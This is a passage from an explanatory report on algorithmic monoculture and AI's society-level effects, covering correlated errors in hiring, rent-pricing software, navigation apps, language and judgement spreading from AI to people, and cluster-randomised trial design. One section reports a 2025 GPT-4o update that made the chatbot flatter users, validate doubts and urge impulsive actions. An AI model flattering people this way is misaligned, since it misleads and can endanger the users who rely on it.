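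These agreement rates show whether models give the same wrong answer, but the table of advisers depends on whether they fail on the same questions. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measured this for commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using three systems for each task. The last column is the product of the three systems' error rates.

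| Task (dataset) | Most accurate system wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Recognising facial emotions (FER+) | 15.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Judging whether a text is positive (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

Someone whose voice one system can't recognise can switch to another, unless all three systems fail to recognise it. Competition did little to help people whom all three failed. Cases that the other two systems also got wrong made up 27% of the errors that a system could have corrected from one year to the next, but only 10% of the actual improvements.

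Those cases may be harder, although Toups and colleagues had no trouble labelling the examples they looked at. Human experts share errors too. Dermatologists were more likely than the AI models to all be right or all be wrong about the same image of skin disease.

Shared training data is probably part of the reason different AI systems give the same answer. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that sharing training data reliably made the same individuals fare badly under different systems. Results were mixed for systems built on the same large model, and depended on how developers had adapted it.

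### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. One risk is that a flaw in the algorithm affects all of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) also proved, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, that sharing a *more accurate* algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual goes wrong.

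In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. The human evaluators make mistakes independently of each other, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any firm. A human evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does 59% of the time. (These percentages come from the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings in which a list is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order.) The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

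| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up with 6.17 instead of 6.21. The best candidate goes unhired 12.9% of the time, compared with 11.6% when each firm used its own evaluator.

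This happens because the algorithm makes the same mistakes about her for both firms. When it ranks her last, neither firm hires her, whereas a second evaluator would have judged her independently. A firm that hires second, after a rival that used the algorithm, averages 5.00 if it also uses the algorithm and would average 5.16 with its own evaluator. But firms choose their method before they know who will hire first, and the firm that hires first averages 7.33 with the algorithm and 7.14 without it. The gain of 0.19 from using the algorithm when hiring first slightly outweighs the loss of 0.16 when hiring second.

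The theorem says that however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that produces this trap, as long as two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

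Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. Kleinberg and Raghavan also describe models in which the conditions fail, including a common one where sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

The effect is usually small. In the example, the trap exists only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that, sharing it is better for both firms than using two evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with a loss of about 4%, and another with three firms where the average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; a different Kleinberg) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that in a more general version, firms choosing for themselves always get at least half of the best achievable total. Their proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that each ranking is more likely to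 put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

The theorem is therefore good evidence that this kind of loss is possible, but weak evidence that it is common. If AI becomes much better than human evaluators at judging candidates, employers will mostly be outside the range where the loss can occur.

### Who is rejected by every employer?

The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers by having them play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. The company used 555 models to screen for 1,746 jobs and, on average, did not recommend 42% of applicants. Employers probably rejected most of these applicants without anyone reading their applications.

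Of the people who applied for four jobs, the models rejected 10% for all four. Of the 522 who applied for ten, they rejected 4% (about 20 people) for all ten. If each application had independently had a 42% chance of rejection, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The study's own baseline, which allows for some jobs being harder to get than others, was also lower than the observed rate at every number of applications.

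Some of this correlation comes from shared data. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so playing badly on one day could count against them in every application for most of a year.

Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant passed 52. But applicants would have needed to apply to 25 jobs similar to the ones they chose to cut their risk of being rejected by every one to 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 jobs would have been enough.

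Good hiring would produce some universal rejection, since a person unsuited to a kind of work should fail more than one test of it. The data don't show how well the rejected people would have done. Bommasani and colleagues point out that rejections were close to independent in an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American firms. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experiment's designers deliberately made the applications about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent employers would agree about some of them even without sharing software.

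The strongest objection to worrying about universal rejection concerns the number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether the firms share an algorithm or not. With separate algorithms, a candidate can still lose out even if every firm ranks her second. (Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 theorem, so this isn't a defence from someone who had overlooked the problem.)

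In simulations by Kim and colleagues, sharing a model had both harms and benefits for job applicants. When 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of the applicants, using language models picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That share would be 0.3% if the firms chose independently and 75% if they all used one model, because every firm would interview the same people. But when each firm could hire only one person, sharing a model let successful applicants choose among more offers, so they got jobs they liked better. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying to many firms. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only twice as likely when they shared a model.

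Employers in the simulation did best with the latest models from different companies. Those models were more alike than randomly chosen models, but they were also more accurate, and the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

The argument about a fixed number of jobs is much weaker for loans, because a bank can lend to everyone who meets its standard. If all banks use the same credit model, a borrower whom the model underrates may get no loan at all, and nobody else gets one in her place. If banks use different models, she has several chances. But a borrower who can't repay also has several chances, so some of the extra loans would be mistakes.

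### Landlords with the same pricing software

A shared adviser can also do harm when its advice is good for everyone who follows it. Suppose two landlords own neighbouring blocks of flats, and the number of flats each can let is

100 − 0.06 × its own rent + 0.02 × the other's rent.

If each sets its rent separately, both charge $1,000 a month, let 60 flats and take in $60,000. Neither can earn more by changing its rent alone, because a higher rent sends tenants next door. If both instead follow software that looks for the rents that maximise their combined income, it recommends $1,250. Each landlord then lets only 50 flats but takes in $62,500, while tenants pay $250 more and 20 more flats in total stand empty. A landlord who ignored the software and charged about $1,040 would take in $65,100, so the arrangement depends on both following the advice.

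Renters and several American states have accused landlords of fixing rents with software from RealPage. Law360's *Renters Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals* describes claims against multiple landlords over their use of the company's revenue management software. A federal court has approved the resulting settlements, according to Strupp (2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

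Other cases against RealPage continue. The company argues that its settlement with the federal government leaves the states with no claim to pursue, but the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia is suing separately, and a judge there has cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

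A settlement doesn't show whether the software raised rents, or by how much. Comparing landlords who use such software with those who don't could easily understate its effect. In the example, a landlord without the software whose neighbour charges $1,250 would raise his own rent from $1,000 to about $1,040, because fewer tenants would leave. This is interference again, since the software would affect the prices of landlords who don't use it.

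### Drivers with the same app

Navigation apps give many people the same advice at once, and that advice can stop being good when they all follow it. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a main road or a side street. The main road takes 20 minutes, plus 1 minute for every 50 drivers on it. The side street takes 10 minutes, plus 1 minute for every 20 drivers on it.

| Drivers on the side street | Side street | Main road | Average |
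|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 min (for the first driver) | 40 min | 40 min |
| 200 | 20 min | 36 min | 33 min |
| About 430 | 31 min | 31 min | 31 min |
| 800 | 50 min | 24 min | 45 min |

The first users save half an hour, and everyone still on the main road saves a little time too. The two routes take equally long when about 430 drivers use the side street. But if 800 drivers have an app that sends them all to the side street because it was empty a few minutes ago, the average trip takes longer than it did before anyone had the app.

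Simulations of real road networks show a similar pattern. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) found that with no apps, most drivers stayed on the freeway while other roads were quick. As app use rose, drivers moved to the other roads, and travel times evened out when about 17% of drivers had an app. The other roads have traffic lights and stop signs and weren't designed for so many cars.

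*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated the recommendations of four services, including Google Maps and TomTom, in Florence, Milan and Rome. In light traffic, the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they did so only while few drivers used them, and the benefit shrank, disappeared or reversed as more drivers joined. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how queues can build up where drivers set out, because the routes they choose can't carry all of them. Whether this happens depends on the share of drivers using apps.

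All of these results come from models, which is hard to avoid because researchers can't take the apps away from half the drivers in Rome for comparison. The models also treat the apps as advisers to individual drivers. An app that most drivers use could instead send 430 of them down the side street and leave the rest on the main road. Every trip would then take about 31 minutes, so nobody would lose by following the advice. This would be much harder to do with separate apps that don't have access to each other's recommendations.

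### One update, 500 million users

Within days, a change to a popular chatbot can alter the advice that hundreds of millions of people receive. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

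OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update and concedes that one default personality can't suit all of them. If the update led one user in 100,000 to do something reckless, that would be 5,000 people. Human advisers flatter their clients too, but a single update can make a shared AI system start flattering all its users in the same week.

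One cause was that OpenAI had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). People liked the answers at first but were less satisfied over time. Researchers who asked users to rate the replies in a single session could have made the same mistake.

The correction spread about as fast as the error had. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and by the next day it had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users within hours. Getting millions of human advisers to stop flattering people would take far longer, if it were possible at all.

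### When is a shared answer better?

In some situations, people need the same answer more than they need the best one. Two friends who lose each other at a festival with four equally good meeting points will find each other 25% of the time if each picks one at random. If both follow an adviser that always names the same one, they meet every time. The same applies to choosing file formats or which side of a corridor to walk on. A shared AI could be very useful in such cases, even if its choice is arbitrary.

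A single system can also be easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture might make discrimination easier to find and remove, because hiring results follow directly from one ranking. With 90 algorithms, who gets a job also depends on how the rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

But somebody has to notice the error before anyone can correct it. Flattery was easy to spot because users knew how the chatbot had behaved the week before. A wrong drug dose that every chatbot has always given is much harder to notice, because a patient who checks with a second chatbot gets the same number. Independent advisers would disagree, giving someone a reason to check.

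Hedden and Raghavan suggest that one system could have both advantages if it averaged the scores of many different algorithms. They prove that such a system can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, but doubt whether it is practical. One difficulty appeared in the Colombian law test, where combining 15 models was worse than using the best one. Averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share, so a developer would need models that learned from different evidence, but the most accurate models currently tend to be the most alike.

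## How does an AI's influence pass from its users to other people?

An AI can change people who never use it. Suppose a man drafts his letters with a chatbot and gradually picks up its favourite phrases, and a colleague who has never opened a chatbot picks them up from him. Nothing the chatbot wrote has to reach her. (Often something does, of course, when he forwards an AI-written email or puts an AI-made picture in a presentation.)

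Second-hand influence can add up even when each step is weak. If everyone who adopts a phrase from the chatbot passes it on to 5% of the 20 people they talk to most, that adds one person for each user who adopted it. A study of users alone would miss half of the effect, which is another case of interference.

An AI can influence its user, who can then influence non-users. A new model can train on what all these people say and write, and go on to influence others. Most studies test only one or two of these three links.

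### Words that people carry into a conversation

In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova describe AI as a "social forcefield" that affects how people deal with each other. They base this on two randomised experiments, only one of which used teams.

In the other study, 97 people at an American university worked alone with ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints, such as one about films that kept buffering. A hidden instruction made the chatbot either warm or formal. Each participant then had a five-minute face-to-face interview with an experimenter who didn't know which version they had used.

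People who answer the same complaints will use many of the same words anyway, so counting shared words would prove little. Riedl and colleagues therefore compared what each participant said with the words their own chatbot used, and then with the words the other version used with someone else. "Sorry", for example, came up for 35 participants with the warm version and three with the formal one, while "please" was common in both. Words common to both versions cancel out, leaving only the effect of the chatbot's style.

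Participants' utterances contained an average of 3.00 words from their own chatbot and 2.79 from the other version (p = 0.0185). The influence therefore seems real but small, at about one extra word in every five utterances. The paper reports roughly one extra word per 20-word utterance, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. The result held when the researchers excluded remarks about the AI itself.

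In this experiment, users picked up words from an AI and then said them to interviewers. The researchers didn't measure how the interviewers spoke, so the experiment doesn't show whether their speech changed too.

In the second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes solving a puzzle on a video call. A voice assistant called the Puzzle Master interrupted at fixed times with recorded messages. Its hints were useful for half the teams and useless or misleading for the rest, and its voice was either an actress's or synthetic.

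These teams would have settled on a shared vocabulary even without help, so Riedl and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison. They measured the change in how often a team used the assistant's word for something the assistant had just mentioned, then subtracted the change over the same period for things it hadn't mentioned. On average, use of the assistant's words for the main parts of the puzzle rose by 6 percentage points, but the four conditions differed.

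| | Human voice | Robotic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful hints | +15 points | +6 points |
| Useless hints | +11 points | −1 point |

Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, although 77% of participants did not consider it a team member.

The claims about how team members related to each other are weaker. Riedl and colleagues conclude from how often people said "we" that a useless assistant with a robotic voice brought teams together, while one with a human voice did the opposite. But each condition had only five teams, and no team worked without the assistant. The test statistic and p-value also don't match for the survey result on whether team members understood the task in the same way.

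Everyone in these teams heard the assistant directly, so the experiment can't show whether the assistant influences people who don't use it. Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably have had similar effects. But they think a chatbot is different because nobody can review everything it tells people, whereas someone can read and correct an instruction sheet.

### A strategy that outlasted the machines

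*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) provides much clearer evidence that an AI's influence can reach people who never encountered it. In the study's game, a player makes ten moves through a network of 12 stops. Each link between stops is worth between −50 and 400 points, and the player sees only the links that lead from stops already visited.

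Someone who avoids losses can earn at most 2,000 points, from ten links worth 200 each. But three links that lose 50 points each lead to a part of the network where links are worth 400 each. A player who takes those losses first can earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points. Few people think of this, because it means choosing a loss when a gain is available.

The experiment had 1,155 human players in 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the groups, three players in the first generation were machines that had learned by trial and error on 1,000 networks. All later players were human. Each saw the average scores of five random players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and repeated that player's moves before playing alone. They knew that some of the five might be machines, but not which. Nobody played the same network twice, so players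 had to learn a general strategy rather than a particular route.

In the human-only groups, one person in 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups with machines, 90% of the second generation chose a machine to learn from, and at least one person in every group learned the strategy. In nine of the 15 groups, people were still using it in the last generation, three steps removed from anyone who had watched a machine play.

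The benefit lasted too, though it shrank. Players in the groups with machines earned 405 points more per network than those in human-only groups in the second generation, and 229 more in the last (95% confidence interval 72 to 407). Six of the 15 groups with machines lost the strategy, which alone would reduce the average advantage from 405 points to about 243, so the groups that kept it seem to have kept most of the benefit. In each generation after the first, 30% to 50% of players in the groups with machines also described the strategy in writing, though they knew the next generation wouldn't see their notes.

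The experiment therefore shows the first two links, from AI to user and from user to non-user. It doesn't test the loop, because the machines learned only from the game, not from the people.

The game also made success unusually easy to recognise. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated a similar set-up, the machines made a lasting difference only if learners chose the teacher with the best score rather than one at random. A colleague who gives investment tips has no average score for others to check, so good strategies may spread less reliably at work than in this game. The strategy also had to be hard enough that people wouldn't find it themselves, but easy enough to learn. In pilot experiments, people discovered simpler strategies without any machine and couldn't pass on more complicated ones.

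### Go players and superhuman programs

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Soon afterwards, professionals began learning from programs that play better than any human, and they still do.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They compared each move with the one a modern Go program would choose. If the program's choice gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the player's move scores 97 out of 100. Scores changed little for the first 66 years and then rose sharply.

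In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) analysed 749,190 moves and also found an improvement, especially early in the game, when players are least certain. The gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved considerably more than older ones, according to the review *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024).

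The players did more than memorise the program's moves. About 40% of the moves in the first study matched the program's choice, but the rest improved as well. Players also got better at moves after the twentieth, when nearly every game differs from all earlier ones. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* reports a similar result in chess. After studying examples, four top grandmasters got better at finding the moves that the program AlphaZero would choose.

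Go players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, so new moves improved more than other moves did. But they were still slightly worse than the rest, so novelty itself probably doesn't explain the better play.

The timing suggests that watching a strong program isn't enough to make Go players better. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, found almost no improvement in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, when players could only study the moves it had made. Players improved after October 2017, when free programs began to show them the chance of winning after any move and how the game might continue. The researchers conclude that people need to see an AI's reasoning to learn from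 it. They may be right, but the free programs also let players ask about any position as often as they liked, so the extra practice could also explain the improvement.

People got better at Go, but the game did not become very different. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) traced the first two moves of 118,348 games between people since 1600. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace of change soon fell back to its level before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings appeared. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because a game can begin with two familiar moves and become new by the eighth.

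The change was modest partly because programs that learned without any human games came to prefer many of the openings people already used. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human moves have become more similar to the programs' choices over the past 300 years, with a steep increase since 2017.

All of this is evidence that people learn from an AI they use. It is much less clear whether they also pass on what they learn, though Go players have many chances to. Beheim says strong opponents usually review a game together afterwards. He also describes how one increasingly popular move disappeared from professional play shortly after Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticised it in 1996.

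South Korean men have to do military service, which left some professionals without access to the programs. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, found that these players did not improve, while those with access did. The players without access must still have played some official games, since their moves are in the data, and many of their opponents had presumably trained with the programs. So they don't seem to have learned much from the programs second-hand, but the evidence is weak because soldiers also have less time to study and to meet other players.

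### A small bias that grew

Chatbots learn largely from people, unlike the best Go programs, which learned by playing against themselves. Chatbots can therefore also pick up people's mistakes and pass them on to others.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed one such mistake from people to an AI and on to new people. First, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

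Next, the researchers trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" 65% of the time. Then 50 new people did the task alongside the network. In each round, they answered, saw the network's answer, and could change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the network's drifted from 51% "more sad" at the start to 61% by the end.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, and only 63% of them were correct. When a program finds little pattern in the answers, it can often score better by giving the more common answer more often than people did. In the extreme case, the answers are random except that 53% of them are "more sad". A program that always says "more sad" then matches 53% of them, and no other strategy does better. Glickman and Sharot tested this case, and the network said "more sad" every time. When they trained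 it on correct answers with the same small bias toward "more sad", it didn't exaggerate the bias.

People didn't amplify the bias in the same way. When a second group studied the first group's answers instead of the network's, they answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not clearly different from the original 53%. The researchers also misled some of the new participants about whose answers they were seeing.

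| Whose answers people saw | What the researchers told them | "More sad" at the start | "More sad" at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's | The AI's | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| The AI's | A person's | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People's | An AI's | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People's | A person's | About 51%, with no clear change | About 51%, with no clear change |

Both the AI's more extreme answers and the label "AI" made people more biased. The label had a particularly large effect on whether people changed their answers, which they did in 33% of disagreements with an AI and 11% of disagreements with a person.

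Good judgement spreads by the same process. In another task, people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while working with one that overestimated by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. People believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were about the same size relative to how they started.

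Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these images and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. The participants had only glanced at the images, as people do when scrolling through social media, so people can pick up an AI's bias without using the AI themselves.

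Of these experiments, the one with the faces comes closest to testing the full loop, but the researchers ran the loop only once. They did not train a second AI on data from the people who had become more biased, so they don't know whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off. They also don't know how long it lasts, and none of the participants passed it on to another person. Still, the result is a problem for models of belief in which the AI repeats people's average error, because this AI made the error four or five times as large.

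### ChatGPT's favourite words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase" far more often than people did. These words soon became more common in scientific abstracts, but this doesn't show that people adopted them, because ChatGPT may have written the sentences they appeared in. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) avoids this problem by studying unscripted conversation on podcasts.

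Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) do the same in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The current version of their study covers 824,634 episodes up to April 2026. They kept only episodes with several exchanges between at least two speakers, and removed scripted ones using a program trained to recognise spontaneous speech.

To estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, the researchers built a synthetic control for it. This is a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and that had followed the same trend before its release. For example, if the estimate for "delve" is 10 of every 1,000 episodes and the word actually appeared in 14.4, its use is 44% higher than expected.

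| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise was clearest in science and technology, where people probably had the most contact with ChatGPT's writing. On sports podcasts, use of "delve" fell slightly (−7%). The rise began to reverse around mid-2024, as the word was becoming known as a sign of AI writing. Speakers may have started to avoid it for that reason, and OpenAI's newer models also use it much less.

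Other words have lasted better, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically credible for only 13. The other eight became less common, and the decrease was statistically credible for two. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, they found no effect on average, so it is unlikely that these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT's release.

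An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot can by itself change someone's vocabulary. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

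The experiment shows that an AI can influence its user, at least for a few minutes. The podcasts show a change in a population but not how it happened. A host who says "meticulous" may have picked it up from ChatGPT, from an article that ChatGPT wrote or from a guest. Some of the change is probably second-hand influence, but the data can't separate it from the rest.

### Which links lack evidence from outside the laboratory?

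None of these studies isolates how an AI's influence passes from users to non-users in ordinary life. Yakura and colleagues explore this only in a simulation, in which people copy the words of their neighbours in a network and one source always uses the same word. When that source has many more contacts than anyone else, as a popular chatbot does, its word spreads much further and reaches people who have no contact with the source.

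This very likely happens at least sometimes in real life, since people pick up words from each other all the time, but the size of the effect is unknown. In the picture game, the chatbot's choice of word changed people's use of it by 36 percentage points. If a listener copied a user as readily as the user copied the chatbot, the second-hand effect would be 0.36 × 0.36, or about 13 points. Real conversations seldom repeat one word as often as the game did, so the usual effect of a single conversation is probably much smaller. Strategies and judgements may spread differently from words, because people can often say a new word without effort but need to understand a new strategy before they can use it.

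The full loop is also untested outside the laboratory. Models train on human text, and people pick up habits from models, but these studies don't follow any habit from one model through people to the next model and back to people. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent check on what AI systems learn. If they are right, fresh human text would do less to remedy model collapse than it seems. The loop could also do much more harm by spreading a bias in how people judge job applicants than by spreading a word like "meticulous".

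Two things might weaken the loop. Developers can correct a habit once they notice it, as OpenAI did with "delve", and people may behave differently when they know they are teaching an AI. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an experiment with a bargaining game in which a player can reject an unfair share of some money, at a cost to themselves. People who believed their choices would help train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, and they kept doing so later when no AI was involved. Most chatbot users, though, are probably not thinking about what the next version will learn from their questions.

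## How can society-level effects be measured and regulated?

An experiment that gives an AI to randomly chosen individuals can produce a badly wrong estimate of its effect on a society, because the people who get the AI also affect the comparison group (interference).

Suppose a school gives half of each class an AI tutor. Those pupils' scores rise by 6 points, and their classmates' scores rise by 4 because the tutored pupils explain things to them. An experiment comparing the two groups would find a gain of 2 points, although the average pupil gained 5. Testing a million pupils would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it. Where people compete, the same comparison overstates the average gain, as it did with cover letters.

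*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers measured both the direct effect of a Facebook feature and the effect that spread through friends. The feature let Americans share that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced 60,000 extra votes among the people who had it and 280,000 more through their friends, so comparing individuals alone would have missed about 82% of the effect.

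Companies often test AI on individuals. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in online retail, six of which randomised individual consumers. It treats interference between participants as a minor concern, partly because few of the platform's users encountered the AI. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but it also means the experiments show what happens when few people have the AI. If an AI-written product description wins a buyer from another seller, total sales may not change once every seller has one.

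### Randomising whole communities

The usual remedy is to randomise groups large enough to contain most of the interference, such as schools or towns. If everyone in some towns gets the AI and nobody in the others does, the difference in average outcomes between the two sets of towns estimates Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), the society-level effect.

This takes many more people, because members of one community resemble each other. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula:

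design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC.

Here *m* is the number of people per community, and the ICC, or intracluster correlation, measures how alike people in the same community are. With 100 communities of 50 people and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 5,000 people give about as much precision as 1,450 independent people would.

| How researchers group 5,000 people | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people |
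|---|---|---|
| No groups | 1 | 5,000 |
| 500 communities of 10 | 1.45 | 3,448 |
| 100 communities of 50 | 3.45 | 1,449 |
| 20 communities of 250 | 13.45 | 372 |
| 5 communities of 1,000 | 50.95 | 98 |

With 5,000 independent people, half of them given the AI, a trial could reliably detect a rise from 50% to about 54%. With 100 communities of 50 people, the rise would have to reach more than 57% to be detected as reliably. Adding communities helps much more than adding people to each one. Doubling the number of communities to 200 raises the equivalent number of independent people from about 1,450 to about 2,900, while doubling the people in each community raises it only to about 1,680. Some outcomes are even harder to study, such as the variety of a town's essays, which is a single number for the whole town, so 100 towns give 100 observations however many people write.

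*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that randomised 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work of doctors there, to see patients with or without advice from GPT-4o. The researchers randomised clinicians instead of the 9,691 patients because a clinician who learned something from the AI while seeing one patient could apply it to the next, even without the AI's advice. They planned for a design effect of 1.5, which means the trial needed 1.5 times as many patients as one that randomised patients individually.

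Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the result was also consistent with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An adjustment can matter this much when the groups are few and unequal, as at the busiest clinic, where 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the AI and 401 saw one without. The two groups of clinicians also worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases, which would shrink any difference between them.

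Randomising whole clinics or schools would reduce that leakage. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) proposes to randomise classrooms or schools so that pupils don't pass AI help to the comparison group. Its fallback is a stepped-wedge design, in which every school gets the AI in successive waves. Schools may accept this more readily, since none misses out. But once the last wave has started, no comparison group remains, so the design suits effects that appear within months. If the developer updates the model between waves, the later schools get a different treatment from the earlier ones.

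A trial that gives an AI tool to some towns and not others has two problems that adding more towns would not solve. First, people in the comparison towns already have chatbots on their phones, so a trial today would mostly measure the effect of adding one more tool. Second, all the towns use the same few models and supply text to them. If an effect passes through the next model's training, it reaches every town at once, so the trial effectively has only one community. To study such effects in a randomised trial, researchers would have to train a separate model for each group.

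### Varying the share of users

*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) studies experiments that first assign each community a share of users, then choose the users at random within it. Comparing non-users across communities shows how other people's use affects them. In the earlier example with ten places, it would show how a non-user's chance of getting one falls as more applicants use the AI, which an ordinary experiment in a single town would miss.

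Liu and colleagues provide one test for whether other people's use affects non-users on average and another for whether it affects any non-user at all. The distinction matters because the average effect can be zero even when some people gain and others lose.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a simple version of this design in a study of more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. The researchers randomised physicians into groups, then offered a chatbot to half the patients of the physicians in one group. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it discussed antibiotics or traditional medicine, but nearly always recommended tests without reservation. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a base of 87%, and the share who had tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

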